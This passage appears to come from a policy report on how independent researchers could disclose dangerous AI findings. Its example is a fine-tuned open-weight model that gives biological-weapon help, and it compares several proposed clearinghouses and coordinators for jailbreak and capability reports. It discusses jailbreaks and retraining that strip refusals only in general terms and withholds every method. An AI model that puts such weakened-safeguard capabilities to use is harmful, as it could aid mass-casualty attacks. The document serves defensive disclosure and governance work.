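If the third step fails, the staff can ask for more detail through the mailbox. If the step succeeds, the reporter's credentials hardly matter. For a closed model, the staff would depend more on the company, which may have changed the model or blocked the jailbreak since the test.

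Repeating the test can be expensive for a very large model, and it creates another dangerous copy that the staff must keep secure. The staff also need the reporter's training data to check that it wasn't the source of the ability. A successful repeat doesn't show whether the answer would work in a laboratory, though a reporter with laboratory experience might be able to help determine that.

The mailbox is essential if the reporter holds back the full method at first to reduce the hazard, because the staff could do little unless the reporter returned.

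### Identity checks or open intake

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, a practice that banks call "know-your-customer" checks. Longpre and colleagues explain that FLARE-AI does not require people to identify themselves when they create a report, but most of the channels they surveyed did not allow anonymity. The recipient of a FLARE-AI report may therefore still require the reporter's name.

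Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say why everyone should undergo these checks, but their clearinghouse would hold submitters to limited NDAs and pay them bounties, which it couldn't do without knowing who they are. Checks would also make it riskier for a company to file false reports about a competitor's model, because it would have to identify itself. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse a system that sends reports to many organizations if it lacks proper access controls.

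The recipient's replies are another risk. Somebody planning an attack could submit a half-finished method as if it were a finding and learn from the staff's questions whether it was correct. Discussing the details with a foreign reporter might also require an export license. Staff could limit both problems by sending unidentified people only a receipt and questions that don't reveal whether the method works.

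The main argument for accepting reports without identity checks is that reporting can expose the reporter to legal risk. A detailed report with a name on it could amount to an admission that its author shared controlled information or broke a developer's terms. A foreign student might fear losing a visa even if no prosecutor would bring a charge. Identity checks would also create a list of people who know how to get weapons information from AI models, and criminals and foreign intelligence services would want that list.

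The need for a name depends on what the channel is trying to do:

| What the channel does | Does it need a verified identity? |
|---|---|
| Reads a short warning | No |
| Repeats a test on an open-weight model | No |
| Asks questions through a mailbox | No |
| Gives public credit | Only when the reporter claims it |
| Pays a reward | Yes |
| Enforces an NDA or embargo | Yes |
| Discusses hazardous details with the reporter | Yes, including nationality |

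Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal fits paid work on closed models, where testers expect rewards and a company can fix a jailbreak during an embargo. It seems wrong for a first warning about an open-weight model. The channel's staff can test such a claim themselves, and they have little reason to insist on a name if the reporter never asks for money or technical details. Rejecting an anonymous report would save some time, but the channel might miss a real finding because the reporter was afraid to sign it.

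## Proposals for a channel that independent finders could use

A channel for anonymous reports is useful only if its staff can judge a claim about a pathogen and know which defenders to contact. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several offices that could do this. Most of the proposals treat AI companies as the main reporters, and few explain how the office would handle a warning from an independent researcher like the doctoral student.

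### The 2024 early-warning plan

The most detailed design is the one that O'Brien and colleagues call Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. It is also the most useful for open-weight models, because it gives agencies and DNA suppliers a large part in the response. It starts from four gaps in the American system:

1. Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and experts had not agreed on which capabilities were dangerous.
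2. Finders had good reasons not to report to the government.
3. No federal office had the task or the resources to coordinate reports.
4. No agency clearly owned some of the risks, particularly new ones such as a model acting on its own.

The second gap affects the student most. Companies worried about leaks of their trade secrets, and O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that confirming a dangerous ability can itself be a crime. Nobody could settle disputes between outside evaluators and companies about how serious a finding was, a problem David Relman had two years later.

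Under the plan, a report would travel as follows:

1. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, ideally in the federal government.
2. The coordinator confirms which kind of risk the report concerns and how urgent it is.
3. The coordinator sends it to a standing working group for that risk.
4. The agency that leads the group verifies the claim and brings in other defenders.
5. If the threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council coordinate the response.

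The Department of Health and Human Services would probably lead the group on biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration the one on nuclear weapons. The groups would rank reports with a scheme modeled on CISA's for software weaknesses, which uses instructions such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act" instead of scores. That suits capabilities well, since defenders mainly need to know what to do. But the people assigning the labels could still disagree. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause 1,000.

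The plan accepts reports from independent researchers but favors companies. O'Brien and colleagues expected the public to send "higher volume, lower credibility reports", some of which might still be important. To speed up sorting, they suggested giving companies, professional evaluators and known experts an electronic signature that would mark their reports as high priority, so the student's report would come after theirs.

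The proposed contents of a report have the same bias. The reporter would describe the tests run during training, the developer's plans for reducing the risk and the computing power used, none of which the student would know. The plan would also leave out training data and fine-tuning techniques (methods of further training), because they are trade secrets that a thief could use. But the student's main evidence is the fine-tuning technique, and nobody could repeat the experiment without it. Outsiders would need a separate, much shorter form.

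### A scenario with a biodesign tool

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with an imaginary biodesign tool, software that proposes new biological structures. After further training on pathogen data, the latest version can design viruses, and its designs are more likely to work than those of earlier versions. Academic biosecurity researchers discover this while testing the tool before its release. They tell the company, which has a legal duty to tell the coordinator. If the company doesn't, the researchers can report to the coordinator through a whistleblower channel.

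The working group on biology checks the finding in a military laboratory and considers which pathogens the tool could produce. Agencies ask the developer to limit access to people who have an institutional affiliation and a plausible purpose. DNA companies develop screening that doesn't depend on similarity to known pathogens. They might also require each design to come with a signed digital certificate showing what the user asked the tool to make. Government scientists explore whether the tool could help them design vaccines.

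The plan's summary describes the tool as open-source, but in the scenario the researchers find the capability while the developer can still withhold the tool, and the risk of someone else publishing a similar one is 6 to 12 months away. The scenario therefore leaves out the hardest problem of open release, which is a tool that is already public. Limits on access would then achieve little, and certificates would work only if suppliers refused designs without them, which would also block honest customers who used other software. Better screening and vaccine research would still help.

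Expecting developers to test models before release may also be optimistic. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) cites a report warning that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments". The first person to notice a problem in such a model could easily be an outsider who downloaded it.

### What $8 million would buy

In their companion memo, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed an initial budget of $8 million a year for the coordinator. This would cover 15 staff at $400,000 each ($6 million), reporting systems ($1.5 million), and outreach and training ($500,000). The office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at a cost of $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Even the lower figure is more than ten times what NASA spends on a railroad safety report.

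If each employee works about 220 days a year, the office has 3,300 working days, or between 3 and 33 days per report. That is enough time to read a claim carefully and ask some questions. But the budget includes no money for retraining large models or running laboratory tests, which the working groups would have to pay for separately.

The estimated number of reports depends mainly on companies. O'Brien and colleagues expected 5 to 10 leading developers to test their models roughly every quarter for several capabilities. If they tested for six, this would produce 120 to 240 reports a year. The top of the estimated range would then leave room for about 760 reports from insiders and the public. If 5,000 reports arrived instead, the office would have $1,600 and about five hours for each, which is too little time for a specialist to properly check an unfamiliar claim about virology.

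### Which agency would run it

O'Brien and colleagues found no obvious host for the coordinator and compared four candidates. Kraprayoon and colleagues chose the Bureau of Industry and Security because it already received company reports under the 2023 executive order.

| Agency | Case for it in 2024 | Drawback for an outside finder now |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received capability reports; knew AI and chips from its work on export controls | Enforces export rules that the finder may have broken; no longer receives the company reports |
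| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Expertise in AI; belongs to NIST, which isn't a regulator | No dedicated route for outsiders |
| CISA | Experience in sharing threat information with companies and agencies; can hold closed advisory meetings | Its reporting systems are designed for software weaknesses |
| Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Access to classified test facilities and nuclear weapons specialists | Much smaller than the others; strongest on nuclear risks |

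CAISI now looks like the best of these for the student. Like NASA in the aviation system, it has no power to punish the people who report to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has become a poor choice. It used an export-control letter against Anthropic in June 2026, and a finder who saw that might reasonably hesitate to send it evidence of a possible export violation.

Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement that companies report, and it did. LawAI, a legal research group, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a warning about a capability usually isn't one. A federal coordinator set up today would therefore receive fewer company reports than Kraprayoon and colleagues expected. Volunteers would matter more, which makes the plan's low priority for unknown reporters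 harder to defend.

According to the memo, tests of the best models in 2024 raised "no immediate concern" about serious misuse, so it proposed only a small office to respond to sudden jumps in ability. That judgment is out of date, and with near-frontier models available for download, many small improvements may be as dangerous as one jump. Several experts warned O'Brien and colleagues about this risk in 2024 and wanted continuous monitoring.

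*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) supports the basic design. It uses the same three roles and lists "independent researchers with secure reporting channels" among the finders. But it adapts the roles to AI systems that developers use internally, which outsiders can rarely test.

### Standard flaw reports and a disclosure center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 co-authors, bases its proposals on the needs of independent researchers. Longpre and Appel summarize the three main ones in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: researchers would use a standard report format, developers would run broad disclosure programs, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected.

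The standard report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. For harmful output, the researcher should also say how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. This frequency helps the recipient distinguish a reliable ability from a chance success, but the researcher would have to generate additional dangerous answers to measure it. For weapons findings, it would be safer for the center's staff to take that measurement.

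Developers would accept reports of safety flaws as well as security bugs, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless they had evidence that the researchers had broken the testing rules. Researchers could submit reports anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduced and fixed the problem. Longpre and Appel say that the email address many companies offer doesn't support this. On these points, the paper offers unaffiliated finders more than the 2024 plan does.

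The Disclosure Coordination Center could send reports to data providers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. It would set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a routing system in which each report would carry tags and organizations would subscribe to the tags they needed. Meta might receive every report about one of its Llama models, for example, while an agency might receive every report about cybersecurity.

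Tags would suit open-weight models because a DNA supplier or health agency could subscribe to biology reports about any developer's model. But automatic delivery would be reckless if it included the details of a weapons finding. The center could send subscribers a short notice and decide case by case who needed the evidence. The FLARE-AI tool already provides part of this system, but it has no special procedure for biological weapons.

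### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a similar body specifically for jailbreaks in August 2026. Their clearinghouse would accept reports year-round and grade them on a scale developed with all the leading companies. Outside specialists would check answers that seemed dangerous. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and receive a bounty.

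The proposals would limit the secrecy agreements that finders sign, so that a company could not keep an embarrassing failure quiet indefinitely. A finder would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable period had passed. The finder could also inform governments and other affected companies.

A developer currently decides how serious a report about its own product is, and has an incentive to choose a low grade. Independent grading would also solve this problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the scale could draw on BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applies the test to 52 models, with questions that a model should refuse to answer for any user, questions it should answer only for vetted researchers,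 and harmless questions it should always answer. The test measures whether a model refuses the right requests. It doesn't measure how dangerous a model is once someone has removed the refusals, although its categories might help a finder describe the kind of answer involved.

The clearinghouse would probably be the best option for someone like Barton-Cooper, who had a jailbreak that the model's developer could fix. It would suit the student less well. The participating developers would pay the bounties, and they have little reason to pay for a finding about another company's open-weight model. The planned figures on how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak would mean little for a model that nobody can fix. The identity checks would also exclude a finder who was afraid to give their name.

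### Three other proposals from 2026

The think tank CNAS wants the government to receive reports itself. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a permanent process at CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). Staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, share the results across the government and authorize public disclosure. They would grade a jailbreak on four scales:

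1. universality: how many kinds of request it works for;
2. depth: whether it works for one question, a conversation or a long task;
3. unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is;
4. diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

The last two scales would suit the student's finding if "diffusion" meant how many people could repeat the retraining. But CNAS doesn't say who may submit a report, whether reporters can be anonymous or when they will get an answer. It also isn't clear whether a finder would need permission to publish. The government can control its own announcements, but a researcher who has signed no agreement may object to asking the NSA for approval.

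In its account of the Fable 5 shutdown, CNAS also says officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", and officials might not have listened to a student who reported the same thing.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reports, which usually follow from a legal duty, from warnings, which organizations share voluntarily and in advance. By this definition, the student has a warning to share. The brief lists researchers as possible participants in such sharing, but describes no way for anyone outside the Forum's member companies to submit anything. The Forum also cautions that an organization may be able to receive reports without being able to act on them.

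A third group includes companies that make or host open models. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents a draft plan for confidentially sharing lessons from AI security incidents, with contributors from Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Cisco and others. Members would send a first report within four business days, publish the basic facts within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe their repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). SAFE is meant for incidents and near misses at member organizations, so the student couldn't use it directly. But if Hugging Face joined, it could use SAFE to confidentially alert other companies after hearing from a finder.

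### A center for classified information

Hersman argues that none of the existing bodies can handle the most sensitive CBRN information. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where intelligence agencies and leading AI companies would exchange classified information about threats and test models together. Companies would supply findings about their models' capabilities, dangerous prompts and signs of suspicious users, and the government would help them understand which risks are realistic.

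The center would have secure buildings, classified computers and staff with security clearances. Companies and agencies would govern it jointly. To persuade companies to take part, Hersman would forbid regulators and police from using the shared information to punish them, and would protect those that acted in good faith from liability. She observes that export law can currently make it safer for a company to stay silent about a dangerous finding. It can also make silence safer for the student, but the proposed protections are for companies.

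A student would need a clearance to join the center, and a foreign student probably couldn't get one. But a coordinator could still send the center difficult questions. Its staff might be able to say whether a model's answer resembled a method that real weapons programs had used. This would help most with nuclear findings, which outsiders can't verify. Defenders could act on the result even if the finder never learned it.

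### Government, nonprofit or mixed

O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government host because of the national security issues and the need for strong protection of the reports. A government office can also bring agencies together more easily than a private group can. Its main weakness is that finders may not trust it. Under their plan, the working group on biology would include the Bureau of Industry and Security, and every working group would include the Justice Department in case a matter led to prosecution. A nervous finder who saw this list might decide not to report.

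A nonprofit could start without an act of Congress and hire more quickly. As a fallback, Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested MITRE or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. They added that a nonprofit might need protection from antitrust law if it passed information between competing companies. Companies could also gain too much influence over a nonprofit that depended on them for money.

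A nonprofit also cannot guarantee secrecy. In 2016 a federal judge confirmed that the Software Engineering Institute had recorded a suspect's internet address during research on the Tor network, and that investigators had obtained it with a subpoena. This is another reason for a host not to keep finders' names.

A channel run jointly by a nonprofit and government seems best for independent finders. The nonprofit would receive the reports, talk to the finders and remove anything that could identify them. It would then pass the evidence to government working groups, which would contact defenders. Agencies would agree in writing not to ask for a reporter's identity unless the reporter appeared to be planning an attack. Congress would still have to protect the reports from subpoenas and public records requests, since O'Brien and colleagues rely on a trade secrets exemption that might not cover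 a student's finding. Passing reports from the nonprofit to government would also take time in an emergency. Nuclear findings should probably go straight to the Energy Department, because the nonprofit might not be allowed to hold them.

### The student's report, from first contact to publication

No such office exists yet, although its main parts do. Suppose Congress has funded a nonprofit intake desk that works with the government groups O'Brien and colleagues describe, and the student decides to use it.

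The student first sends a short warning that leaves out the model's answer, the name of the pathogen and the training data. The warning includes the exact version of the original model, the fact that the risk is biological, and the rough cost of the retraining. The student also explains whether other models gave similar answers, who else knows, and whether a paper is planned. Someone at the desk replies within three business days with a case number and a private mailbox for the student.

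This first step is the best protection against being overwhelmed by reports. If a trained reader needs 15 minutes for each short warning, reading 5,000 would take 1,250 hours, which is less than one person's working year. The desk could then ask for details about the few that seemed new and serious. It might still read reports from known experts first, but it should reserve some time for strangers, or it will learn mainly from people who already have contacts.

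If the warning looks credible, the desk asks for the method and explains how to encrypt it. Before sending anything, the student gets confirmation that only people allowed to see the material under the export rules will open it. The student then sends the training recipe and a small sample of the answers, but not the altered weights, because staff can recreate those.

A collection of such reports would attract spies and criminals. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the coordinator collect only what it needs to sort reports, and handle information according to how sensitive it is. The intake desk could keep a list of cases on one system and the evidence on computers without an internet connection, then delete the evidence once the working group had what it needed. A theft from the desk could still expose many findings at once. But without the desk, the evidence would stay on students' laptops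 and in their email, which are much easier to break into. Students should also delete or encrypt copies that are no longer needed.

Next, specialists would repeat the retraining and compare the altered model with others. Many reports would presumably end here because the answer was wrong or available in a textbook. In those cases, the desk would tell the student, who could publish freely. If the answer still looked dangerous, the working group might test a harmless version of the step in a laboratory. Testing everything, as the biodesign scenario seems to imply, could mean creating the pathogen that defenders were trying to prevent.

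Suppose the specialists conclude that the help is real and that a competent graduate student could repeat the retraining in a weekend. The group on biology now has to warn defenders without spreading the method. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sending reports to a whole group at once, perhaps through a mailing list. Their proposed group on biology has 17 agencies, offices and advisory bodies, which is too many to trust with the details of this finding, and most of them need only a summary. DNA suppliers need to know which features to look for in an order, and health officials which disease to prepare for. The developer should get enough detail to test its next model, and the hosting platform enough to look for altered copies.

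None of this removes the original model from anyone's computer, and DNA suppliers can't block a step that requires only common equipment and a microbe people can collect from soil. In that case the report may lead to little more than medical preparations and better tests for future models. The coordinator should tell the student this plainly, because a finder who expects a fix may mistake a slow response for neglect and go to the press.

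The coordinator should also base the embargo on what defenders still have to do, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give companies a reasonable time to fix a jailbreak. It might agree with the student to review the case after 90 days and extend the embargo only if a defender still had a specific task to finish, such as updating its screening software. If somebody else published the method in the meantime, the coordinator would warn all the defenders immediately. The student has signed no contract and could leave the arrangement at any time, so giving the student regular updates would do more than threats to keep the embargo intact.

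Finally, the student publishes a paper reporting that modest retraining gave an open-weight model a dangerous biological ability, and that independent specialists confirmed it. The student withholds the training recipe and the answers, perhaps permanently. The paper could include one example question from the test with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed, as Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends.

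Whether to name the model is harder to decide. Naming it would help other hosts and users respond, but would also show attackers which file to download. It seems reasonable to wait until the main DNA suppliers have updated their screening, and then name the model if its strength in biology is already well known.
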